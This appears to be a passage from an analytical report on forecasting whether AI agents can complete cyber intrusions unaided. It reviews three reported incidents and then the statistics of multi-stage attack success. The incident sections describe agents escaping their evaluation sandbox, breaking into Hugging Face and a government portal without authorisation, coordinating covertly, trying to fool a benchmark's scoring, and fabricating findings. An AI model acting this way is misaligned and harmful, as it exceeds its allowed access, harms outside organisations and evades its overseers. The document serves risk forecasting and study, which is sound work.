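| Date | Detected in September 2025 | July 2026 | June 2026 |
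| Who chose the target | Human operators | The agents | The agent |
| Stages the AI completed | Reconnaissance to data theft, in a handful of cases | Reconnaissance to data theft | Reconnaissance, entry and copying of files, on one server |
| Human part during the attack | Approval at three points | None known | None reported |
| Who noticed first | The model's developer | The victim | The model's developer, about eight weeks later |
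| Reported harm | Access to technology companies and government agencies, with some data stolen | Theft of credentials, private code and five customer datasets | Access to non-public files, but no known loss of personal data |

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

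The operators picked the targets and built the software that divided each attack into small tasks and tracked progress. They also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in at three points: to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, to authorise the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and to decide which data to take.

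Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. On these figures, the operator supplied at most about 14% of the working time.

Anthropic based its percentage on the pace and volume of activity, so it measures the amount of work rather than who made the decisions. The campaign was not autonomous from end to end because the attacks needed the operators' approval, although Anthropic calls it the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

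It is harder to tell whether Claude needed these approvals or the operators simply wanted them. A spy agency has good reason to decide for itself when to risk exposure, and would probably supervise a junior human hacker in the same way. But at least some of the supervision was necessary, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

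The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools and put its own effort into connecting them to the model. A forecaster waiting for AI to write advanced exploits would have had no warning of this campaign.

Anthropic detected the group because of its sustained activity, then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims. The damage may have continued after that, because Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' systems to other teams, who would not have needed Claude to use it.

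### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Ten months later, AI agents completed a full attack chain against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed or intended the attack. OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be very persistent. Some of the agents left their test environment and reached the internet.

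OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks. They collected login details that users had accidentally exposed online, found flaws in the company's systems, and ran their first command on one of its servers on the afternoon of 11 July. That evening they set up a way to control several servers remotely. They went from a single compromised process to administrative access in more than one group of servers in under 13 hours. They copied private source code about 33 hours after the first command.

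People were involved only in preparation, before the attack began. OpenAI's staff set the tasks, launched the agents, provided the computing power and reduced the safeguards. *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, states that no human directed the attack.

Whether the agents reached their objective depends on what it was. OpenAI writes that they "successfully completed" their objectives. But according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the post-mortem concluded that they had failed, because they were trying to get the answers to ExploitGym and got partial answers to a different test, CyberGym. Two employees of the AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation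 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they write that they think the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. The disagreement matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, because an ordinary intruder looking for source code and credentials would have obtained both.

#### Hundreds of agents working together

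According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others, and METR says the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

The incident is therefore evidence about a large group of agents that shared discoveries over several days, while AISI's ranges measure what one agent can do in a single run with a fixed token budget. An agent that would fail such a test alone could still help a group, because it only has to find one thing the others lack.

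It is also hard to say how much each model could do. The research model carried out most of the intrusion. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a method that another agent had found, but the system blocked its attempts to get wider access. Sperisen and colleagues had seen a similar problem on a much smaller scale, when one model used progress that another had left on a target. It would be a mistake to credit GPT-5.6 Sol with the whole intrusion, particularly since it later failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

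The agents' reasons for attacking are weak evidence of how well they could attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI later gave agents the instructions and software it uses in its coding product. In preliminary experiments, this reduced the rate at which they compromised systems outside their task to less than 1% of its original level. The result is reassuring about accidental intrusions but much less so about deliberate ones, since a human attacker would instruct the agents to break in.

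#### Skilled steps and noise

The Cloud Security Alliance based its post-mortem partly on a meeting with nearly 700 security chiefs, more than 50 of whom contributed to the text (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The post-mortem describes an intruder that was brilliant in places and incoherent in others. The agents found previously unknown flaws and combined several weaknesses to take over production systems. But they also issued malformed and pointless commands, filled logs with thousands of lines of meaningless text, and repeated actions that had already worked. The post-mortem suggests that parallel copies had lost track of each other's work.

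The agents were also bad at hiding their activity. They left encryption keys behind, which helped investigators work out what had happened, and they controlled part of the attack through Hugging Face's own services. According to the post-mortem, no human would have chosen such a clumsy route.

The noise did not save the defenders, however. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face said the path that worked was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands that failed, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. A human team that made so many mistakes would run out of time or patience, but an agent can fail thousands of times and still succeed if one attempt works before anyone shuts it out.

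A low rate of sensible actions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will fail to complete an intrusion, though it is better evidence that a watchful defender could catch the agent. Agents may remain detectable for a while, since evasion improved little in Irregular's later tests. The post-mortem warns that its observations may not hold for better models, or for agents working under an experienced human.

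#### Detection and damage

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI linked its own investigation to the attack only on 20 July, when credentials it had found matched ones that Hugging Face knew were stolen.

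OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. A security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrative control of an internal service. It fixed that problem and resumed its cyber tests two days later. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

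Hugging Face had people who could respond to an attack, unlike the networks in AISI's tests. The intrusion took place largely over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The case shows that agents can get far before a real security team stops them, but not how they would do against a team that responds quickly. The defenders may not have been the only reason the attack ended. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

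The agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. But the company still had to replace its credentials and rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, iTnews reports, partly because responders could not tell harmless test code from genuine malware. The agents also used stolen or exposed credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

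### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the public did not learn of it until September. The website belongs to Services Australia and publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal without an account or password early in the morning of 19 June, Australian time.

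In this short attack chain, the agent found the portal, exploited a flaw and read files, all on one server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had set up lasting access, taken credentials or seen patient records. In *Press conference* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Australia, Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor" and saying that the system had not "been in any way compromised". Marles's second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email to the agency, in which the company said that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and created a test file on the server.

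The case adds little to what tests had already shown about exploitation. It is mainly useful as evidence about how agents choose targets, which most tests leave out. The agent picked one organisation, failed, and picked another that might have similar information. The Hugging Face agents also chose their own victim. In both cases the choice followed from a narrow task, so neither shows that an agent could judge which of many companies would be most worth robbing.

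Nobody at Services Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing past agent activity and had recorded it internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed the agency four weeks later. The agency's security team saw the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

### Selection bias in the record

A documented intrusion proves that something has happened at least once, under the conditions of that case. The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence that AI agents can get from outside a live network to private data without human direction, but it does not show how often they would succeed if they tried.

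Hugging Face was also an unusual target because it processes data that other people upload. The agents entered through that process, which the company describes as a point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". The pump company from the earlier example has no such service, so an agent would have to get in some other way, perhaps by deceiving an employee. None of the three intrusions, as reported, involved deceiving an employee.

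To estimate a success rate, a forecaster needs to know how many attempts failed, and the public record rarely includes failures. The number of published successes is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the chance that somebody detects and publishes a success. Three published cases could come from six attempts with a 50% success rate if every success became public, or from 3,000 attempts with a 1% success rate if one success in ten became public.

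The espionage campaign comes closest to providing a success rate. If a "handful" means between three and six, the group succeeded against 10–20% of its targets. But this rate is per organisation, not per attempt, and people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic also counted only the intrusions it could confirm, so the true number of successful intrusions may be higher.

OpenAI's figures are even less useful as a denominator. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to the released documents. Most of those agents presumably had no reason to break into anything, so the tiny rate of one breach in billions of runs would be almost useless for predicting how an agent instructed to attack would perform.

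Undetected intrusions distort the record in the other direction. Services Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI kept logs, searched them and sent an email, which a criminal would not do. The public record therefore probably overstates how often attempts succeed, because failures go unreported, and understates how many intrusions have succeeded.

Known intrusions may make AI agents look clumsier than they are. The Cloud Security Alliance lists repeated actions and hallucinated text in logs among the signs that an attack is AI-driven. Investigators who rely on such signs will recognise careless agents most easily, and could mistake a quiet, competent agent for a human or miss it altogether.

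The dates in the record are unreliable for similar reasons. In July, the Cloud Security Alliance called the Hugging Face intrusion the first publicly documented fully autonomous cyberattack. In November, Google's analysts made a similar claim about a different attack, by Russian-speaking hackers. The two claims may use different definitions, since nobody at OpenAI intended an attack. The Medicare breach happened before both claims but became public between them. The date of the first report is only the latest possible date for the first event, so a forecaster who treats it as the date when agents became capable will tend to put that date too late.

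The number of recorded intrusions also depends on how an incident is defined. In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), discussed a press report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant acted without approval on someone else's system, but this was hardly an intrusion in the attack-chain sense. AISI published a report the same month on unsanctioned actions by agents under test. Counting such cases as intrusions would make agents appear to attack companies far more often than the evidence supports.

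Developers could reduce some of these biases by publishing failed attempts as well as successful ones. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident includes several failed attempts, such as the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that reached a server and got no further. If developers systematically recorded where agents stopped, forecasters could begin to estimate success rates by stage on real networks, which they can now do only for simulated ones.

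## From stage results to the chance of a completed intrusion

To estimate the chance that an agent completes a whole intrusion, a forecaster has to combine its success rates at each stage of the attack. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to know whether the rates can validly be combined, and whether success at one stage makes success at the next more or less likely.

### The product formula

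An agent completes an intrusion only if it gets through every stage that the intrusion requires. The chance of this is the chance that it passes the first stage, multiplied by the chance that it passes the second given that it passed the first, and so on:

P(complete) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given 1) × P(stage 3, given 1 and 2) × …

Suppose an agent gets into the pump company's network in 50% of attempts. From there it reaches the file server 60% of the time, and from the file server it gets the design files out 80% of the time. It therefore completes the intrusion in 24% of attempts (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). In RangeBench, Kimi K3 took over the first machine in 73.8% of its runs and finished the attack in 75.5% of those. Multiplying these rates gives the published completion rate of 55.7%.

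The formula holds for any attack in which all the stages are necessary, provided that each rate after the first is conditional. That means the tester measured it only on runs that had already passed the earlier stages. Tests of separate skills don't supply conditional rates, because each test starts afresh. A forecaster can fill the gap by assuming that the stages are independent, so that earlier success makes no difference to later success. Under that assumption, a long chain needs very reliable steps:

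| Success rate at each stage | Chance of completing 9 stages | Chance of completing 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 3% |
| 95% | 63% | 19% |
| 99% | 91% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the completion rate over 32 steps, though the same improvement looks small in a test of one skill. Small errors in the estimates compound in the same way. If a forecaster puts every step at 96% when the true rate is 95%, the forecast completion rate is 27% instead of 19%.

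The two chain lengths in the table describe the same network. AISI divides the attack on The Last Ones into 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. A completion rate of 30% corresponds to a success rate of 96.3% per step or 87.5% per milestone, so a success rate per stage means little without the number of stages.

Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently can make the estimated chance of a completed intrusion far too low or far too high. Suppose again that each of 32 steps succeeds in 95% of attempts. If every step fails in the same 5% of attempts, the agent completes the chain 95% of the time. This pattern is more likely if one general strength, such as keeping track of a plan, helps at every step. If the failures are spread across different attempts, there are enough of them to stop every attempt, so the agent may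 never finish. That could happen if the methods that work best early on also raise the alarms that end the attack later.

### Where runs stop on The Last Ones

Results on The Last Ones allow a rough test of the simplest assumption, that all 32 steps are independent and equally hard. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, so the success rate per step, *p*, would be 96.3% (the 32nd root of 0.3). An agent completes step *k* only if it passes all of the first *k* steps, so the expected number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³², or about 18. AISI recorded an average of 22.

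Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. If every step were equally likely to succeed, one completion in ten would imply a 93.1% success rate per step and an average of about 12 steps completed, but CAISI reports that the model reached step 17 on average.

The difference comes from the unfinished runs. If every step were equally hard, these runs would have averaged about 12 steps for Mythos Preview and 10 for Kimi K3. They actually averaged about 18 and 15. With so few runs, chance could explain either gap by itself, but it is unlikely to explain both.

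The calculation also works in reverse. The next table uses the average number of steps completed to calculate what the completion rate would be if every step were equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Average steps | Completion rate implied by equal steps | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
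| Most capable US models (July) | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The implied rate is too high in every row. For the first three models combined, it would give about nine completions in thirty attempts, but they completed four. A forecaster who predicted completion from average progress would have been consistently too optimistic on this network.

The most likely explanation is that failures cluster at particular steps. In the simplest version, Mythos Preview reliably passes every step except the one after step 18, which it passes three times in ten. Its average would then be about 22 steps (0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 18), as AISI observed. The real pattern is probably more complicated, since GLM-5.2 usually stalled much earlier, at around step 11.

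The steps also differ in how much work they require. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, reports a best run of 22 out of 32 steps. That is 69% of the steps, but they would take a human expert only about 6 hours, or about 43% of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack. (It later raised the estimate to 20 hours.) On the earlier estimate, each of the last ten steps takes an expert about three times as long, on average, as each of the first 22.

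When most failures bunch at one step, a forecaster should not expect general improvement to raise the completion rate smoothly, as it would if all steps were equally hard. Getting better at the other 31 steps makes almost no difference, but a model that learns to pass the hard one may go from rarely finishing to nearly always finishing. Such a jump would fit the contrast on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models.

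### How much ten runs can show

Completion rates from a few runs are very uncertain. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples, the "exact" method is more cautious and gives slightly wider intervals than the Wilson method.

| Result | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones: 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0–28% |
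| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones: 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 2–40% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April: 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, newer version: 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 31–83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 76–100% |

The intervals for the first four results all overlap when calculated by the exact method. With the Wilson method, the intervals for Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview fall just short of overlapping. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs but may still have been capable of the attack, because a model that succeeded a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs in about 6% of such tests. Constantin and others reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve of its runs, but its true success rate on that network could be well below 100%. A model with a 74% success rate would complete all twelve runs nearly 3% of the time.

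To show a success rate of at least 90%, a tester would need about 36 successes without a failure, and to show 99%, about 370. At $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, the computing would cost roughly $6,000 and $62,000. These sums are small for a government institute, so evaluators could narrow the intervals considerably, but the extra runs would still cover only that one network.

Even ten runs of the whole attack can give a fairly precise estimate of the average success rate per step. With three successes in ten, the Wilson interval puts that rate between 93.3% and 98.4%, assuming every step is equally likely to succeed. Measuring one step that precisely in isolation would take well over a hundred attempts, and the tester would have to repeat this for the other 31 steps, still without learning whether the steps are independent. It is therefore better to test whole attacks when a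 suitable cyber range exists.

### Errors that make the estimate too high

If there are no whole-chain results, a forecaster has to assemble an estimate from separate tests, and several common mistakes inflate it.

Combining the best score at each stage, regardless of which AI model achieved it, can overstate the chance of a completed intrusion. Suppose model A gets into 90% of networks and can cross 20% of those it enters, while model B gets into 30% and can cross 80% of those. Their completion rates are 18% and 24%. A chart of the "best AI performance" at each stage would show 90% and 80%, which multiply to 72%, far above either model's rate. An attacker could use both models, and some attackers already combine several. But the second model would have to work from whatever the first one left behind, and only a test of the combined system would show how well that works.

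Older results on the capture-the-flag benchmark Cybench show how easily such figures get mixed up. Yan reports that in 2024 the best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks unaided. When testers divided the tasks into guided steps, the best agent, using o1-preview, completed 46.8% of the steps. Because the two figures come from different models and count different things, the difference of 29 percentage points doesn't measure how much harder it is to work without guidance. Yan's account does suggest that combining findings was part of the difficulty, since agents could find the pieces of a solution and still fail to put them together.

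A forecaster also shouldn't count an ATT&CK tactic as covered just because an agent has used one of its techniques. The current matrix averages about 15 techniques per tactic. An agent that moves between machines with a stolen password has shown only that it can do so where a stolen password is enough. If a stolen password is enough at four companies in ten, the forecaster should enter a probability closer to 40% than to 100% for Lateral Movement. A long intrusion may also need the same tactic several times, against machines with different protections.

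Granted access has a similar effect. When a range supplies a foothold, its completion rate measures only what happens after entry, so the success rate for getting in is in effect set at 100%. Zero Energy's misconfigured router, which Thesis9 calls a head start, had the same effect by accident. If an agent could get into only 30% of comparable companies from outside, it could succeed in twelve out of twelve attempts from a foothold and still have an overall success rate of 30% or less.

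The last of these errors is to ignore what an agent carries from one stage to the next. A test of a single stage begins with a clean machine, a full token budget and all the information the task requires. In a real chain, the agent may start a stage with half its budget gone, a long record of failed commands to search through and a wrong belief about which password works. It may also have set off an alert. Irregular lists "recovery from state inconsistencies" among the abilities that CyScenarioBench measures and isolated tasks often miss. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains that the company had to extend its scoring system, SOLVE, before it could score whole operations.

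David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said in July that evaluators were "very far away from measuring" whether an agent could do something dangerous in a real environment, even though his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Zero Energy has since narrowed the gap between tests and real environments, although it had no security team.

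### Errors that make the estimate too low

The product formula can also understate the danger, because it treats the attack as a single pass through a fixed list of stages.

Retries matter most, especially when the agent can repeat one step instead of the whole attack. If an attack has 32 independent steps and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each, it finishes in a single pass 19% of the time. Allowing one restart of the whole attack raises that to 35%. Allowing one retry of each failed step instead, with the same odds, raises the success rate per step to 99.75% and the chance of finishing to 92%. This may be one reason agents that make many mistakes, like those that attacked Hugging Face, can still succeed. An active defender reduces the benefit of retrying, since each failure is another opportunity to notice the intruder.

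Published completion rates from ranges already include any retries the agent made within a run, so a forecaster using those rates should not count them again. Repeated or parallel runs, however, do raise the chance of at least one success. For an agent that succeeded in three of ten attempts, that chance is an estimated 66% over three independent attempts and 97% over ten.

That calculation fails if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts on half of all company networks and never succeeds on the other half. Its average success rate is 30%, but ten attempts on a randomly chosen company raise its chance to only about 50%. Parallel copies of one model share weaknesses, so they may all fail at the same hard step. Copies can also do better than the calculation implies if they share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did.

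Alternative routes also raise the chance of a completed intrusion. If an attacker has two independent ways in, and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51% (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3). A forecaster who models only one route will underestimate the chance. Some stages may also be unnecessary. For example, a fast attacker may finish before it needs lasting access, so a low score for Persistence should not always lower the product.

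Finally, a limit on tokens or turns can make an agent fail when it would have succeeded given more of them. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, and AISI notes that the person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to do this.

Retries and larger budgets help an agent only at stages where its chance of success is above zero. An untested entry stage could therefore outweigh all the upward adjustments, so a forecaster should estimate it separately instead of assuming that errors in the two directions roughly cancel out.

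### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made the most detailed public attempt at this kind of calculation. Its 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, set out a six-part scenario of criminals attacking a large company but estimated the chance of success for only one step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole attacks.

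One study examined how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. It calculated expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

They began with nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The scenarios range from an amateur who sends fraudulent invoices to a leading state's cyber unit that steals weapons designs. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they chose attacks where they expected AI to help.

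They then divided each attack into ATT&CK tactics, and kept a tactic only if failure there would stop the whole attack. Each tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attacker needs all of them to succeed. In a few cases they considered separate techniques within a tactic. The attacker might need every technique, might need only one and be able to try them all, or might have to choose one and rely on it. This partly addresses the problem of treating one technique as a whole tactic.

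Next, they estimated a baseline for attackers who get no significant help from AI, using incident reports, industry surveys and an expert's review. Their worked example is a ransomware gang of about ten people that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data and encrypts their files. The most likely values were:

| Tactic | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% |
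| Resource Development | 100% |
| Initial Access | 60% |
| Execution | 50% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% |
| Discovery | 85% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% |
| Collection | 90% |
| Command and Control | 90% |
| Exfiltration | 85% |
| Impact | 80% |

The tactics' success probabilities multiply to 6.4%, although each is at least 50%. This figure doesn't include the chance that the victim pays. If ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the expected damage is $102 million a year.

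The two preparation stages have values of 100% because Murray and colleagues assume that an attack begins only once preparation is complete, so a failure there means fewer attempts. They also leave out Defense Evasion in this scenario because the attacker's ability to avoid detection already affects the chances at the other stages, and including it would count the same difficulty twice.

### From benchmark scores to expert estimates

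To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues needed a measure of ability they could link to each tactic. They looked at about two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They used BountyBench for Initial Access, Execution and Privilege Escalation, and Cybench for Lateral Movement and Impact, though they say neither benchmark is an ideal fit for Lateral Movement.

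Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve everything up to a certain task. Real models don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty. The best one on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47. Murray and colleagues added up the five ranks and treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect. It removes the unevenness in a model's abilities, which matters for an attack chain because strength at one stage can't make up for weakness at another.

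Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The study covered only the ransomware scenario described above, which alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as one of five kinds of specialist.

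The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others that a computer can use to calculate the result. They used Monte Carlo sampling, drawing values at random many times. For each draw, they selected one expert, picked a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Thousands of draws produce a range of possible answers instead of a single number. Because each draw uses only one expert, the estimates of someone who is optimistic about attackers at every stage are not mixed with those of less optimistic experts within a draw.

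### Which tactics gained most

The summary by Murray and colleagues lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the tactics where AI helped most across the scenarios. The detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. The pattern was inconsistent, and in some scenarios Initial Access was less likely to succeed with AI.

For the ransomware gang, the simulated experts gave these most likely values:

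| Tactic | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With an AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the other tactics at their baseline values, the product rises from 6.4% to about 10% and then to 13%. The gang's chance of success doubles even though no tactic improves dramatically.

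However, multiplying the most likely value for each tactic can give a figure several times higher than the most likely result of a full simulation, so the two are not directly comparable. In the full simulation, the most likely chance of success with the best AI of October 2025 was only 1.6%, and the middle 90% of draws ran from 0.4% to 15%. The results fall this low because the estimates for single tactics are very wide (18% to 93% for Initial Access), and one low value is enough to make the whole product low.

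The best AI of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the central estimate stays the same. The apparent reduction is therefore partly a product of the method.

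### Human and simulated experts

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The humans therefore expected AI to cause a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Forecasts of completed intrusions depend mainly on the probabilities, where the two groups were closer. Even small differences in these probabilities compound. If the probability for each of the five tactics in the last table were 6% too low, the estimated chance of success would be 27% too low.

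Agreement between the groups does not show that either is right, since nobody has measured the true values. The simulated experts' estimates varied less than the humans', perhaps because all five specialists were the same AI model. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less benefit from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans also made mistakes. One gave an estimate for an AI-assisted attacker that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability.

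The discussion among the human experts is in some ways more useful than their numbers. On Lateral Movement, some argued that an AI capable of hours of trial and error would help a great deal, while others replied that so many attempts could alert the defenders. A higher benchmark score would not settle this disagreement about detection.

### Dependence between stages

Murray and colleagues start from the correct product formula, in which each tactic's probability of success is conditional on success at all earlier tactics. To keep the questions manageable, they asked experts to assume only that the previous tactic had succeeded. The two assumptions are equivalent if success at the previous tactic implies success at all earlier ones, which is true when any failure ends the attack.

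Recording each stage only as a success or failure loses information about how the attacker succeeded. A quiet entry and a noisy one both count as successes, although the noisy one makes the next stage harder. Murray and colleagues say that their risk models do not capture these partial failures. Linking several tactics to the same benchmark helps a little, because an AI that does well at one tactic will then tend to do well at the others in the models.

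Repeated tactics also make the estimates harder. An attacker may move between machines many times, and a method that works once often works again. The experts had to combine all of those moves into one probability in their heads. On The Last Ones, failures seem to cluster at particular steps, and a single probability for all lateral movement would hide which steps those are.

### Limits for forecasting

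The risk models also hold defences constant while AI improves, and assume that attackers have full access to what the AI can do. If safeguards or better defences stopped some attacks, the results would be too high. Like the public record of AI intrusions, the baseline lacks data on failures, because attackers seldom publish them. One of the estimates behind the 200 attempts a year, for example, started from known successes and assumed that about one attempt in ten succeeds.

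Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and say the results are not a forecast. Forecasters of end-to-end autonomy have another reason for caution, because the risk models estimate uplift to human attackers. In the ransomware scenario, ten people plan the attack, carry information from one stage to the next and decide what to do when something fails. The rise from 60% to 77% at Initial Access estimates how much more often those people would get in with an AI's help. To adapt the method to an unaided agent, a forecaster would have to replace each value with the agent's own success rate, measured on runs where the same agent had completed the earlier stages.

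## Trend lines and expert forecasts, checked against events

The product formula estimates the chance that current agents will succeed. To predict when agents will complete a full intrusion unaided, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast they are improving. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

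### How evaluators estimate a time horizon

METR developed the method for software engineering, and several groups have since applied it to hacking. It has four steps:

1. Evaluators collect tasks of very different lengths and measure or estimate how long a human expert takes on each.
2. They run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to task length.
3. They read off the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. That length is the model's time horizon.
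4. They repeat this for the best models of each period, plot the horizons against release dates and fit an exponential curve, which gives the doubling time.

Sean Peters, a software engineer who applied the method to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), gives the curve in the second step as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. Exam designers use the same formula to compare students who answered different questions. METR measured difficulty by how long an expert takes, on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty.

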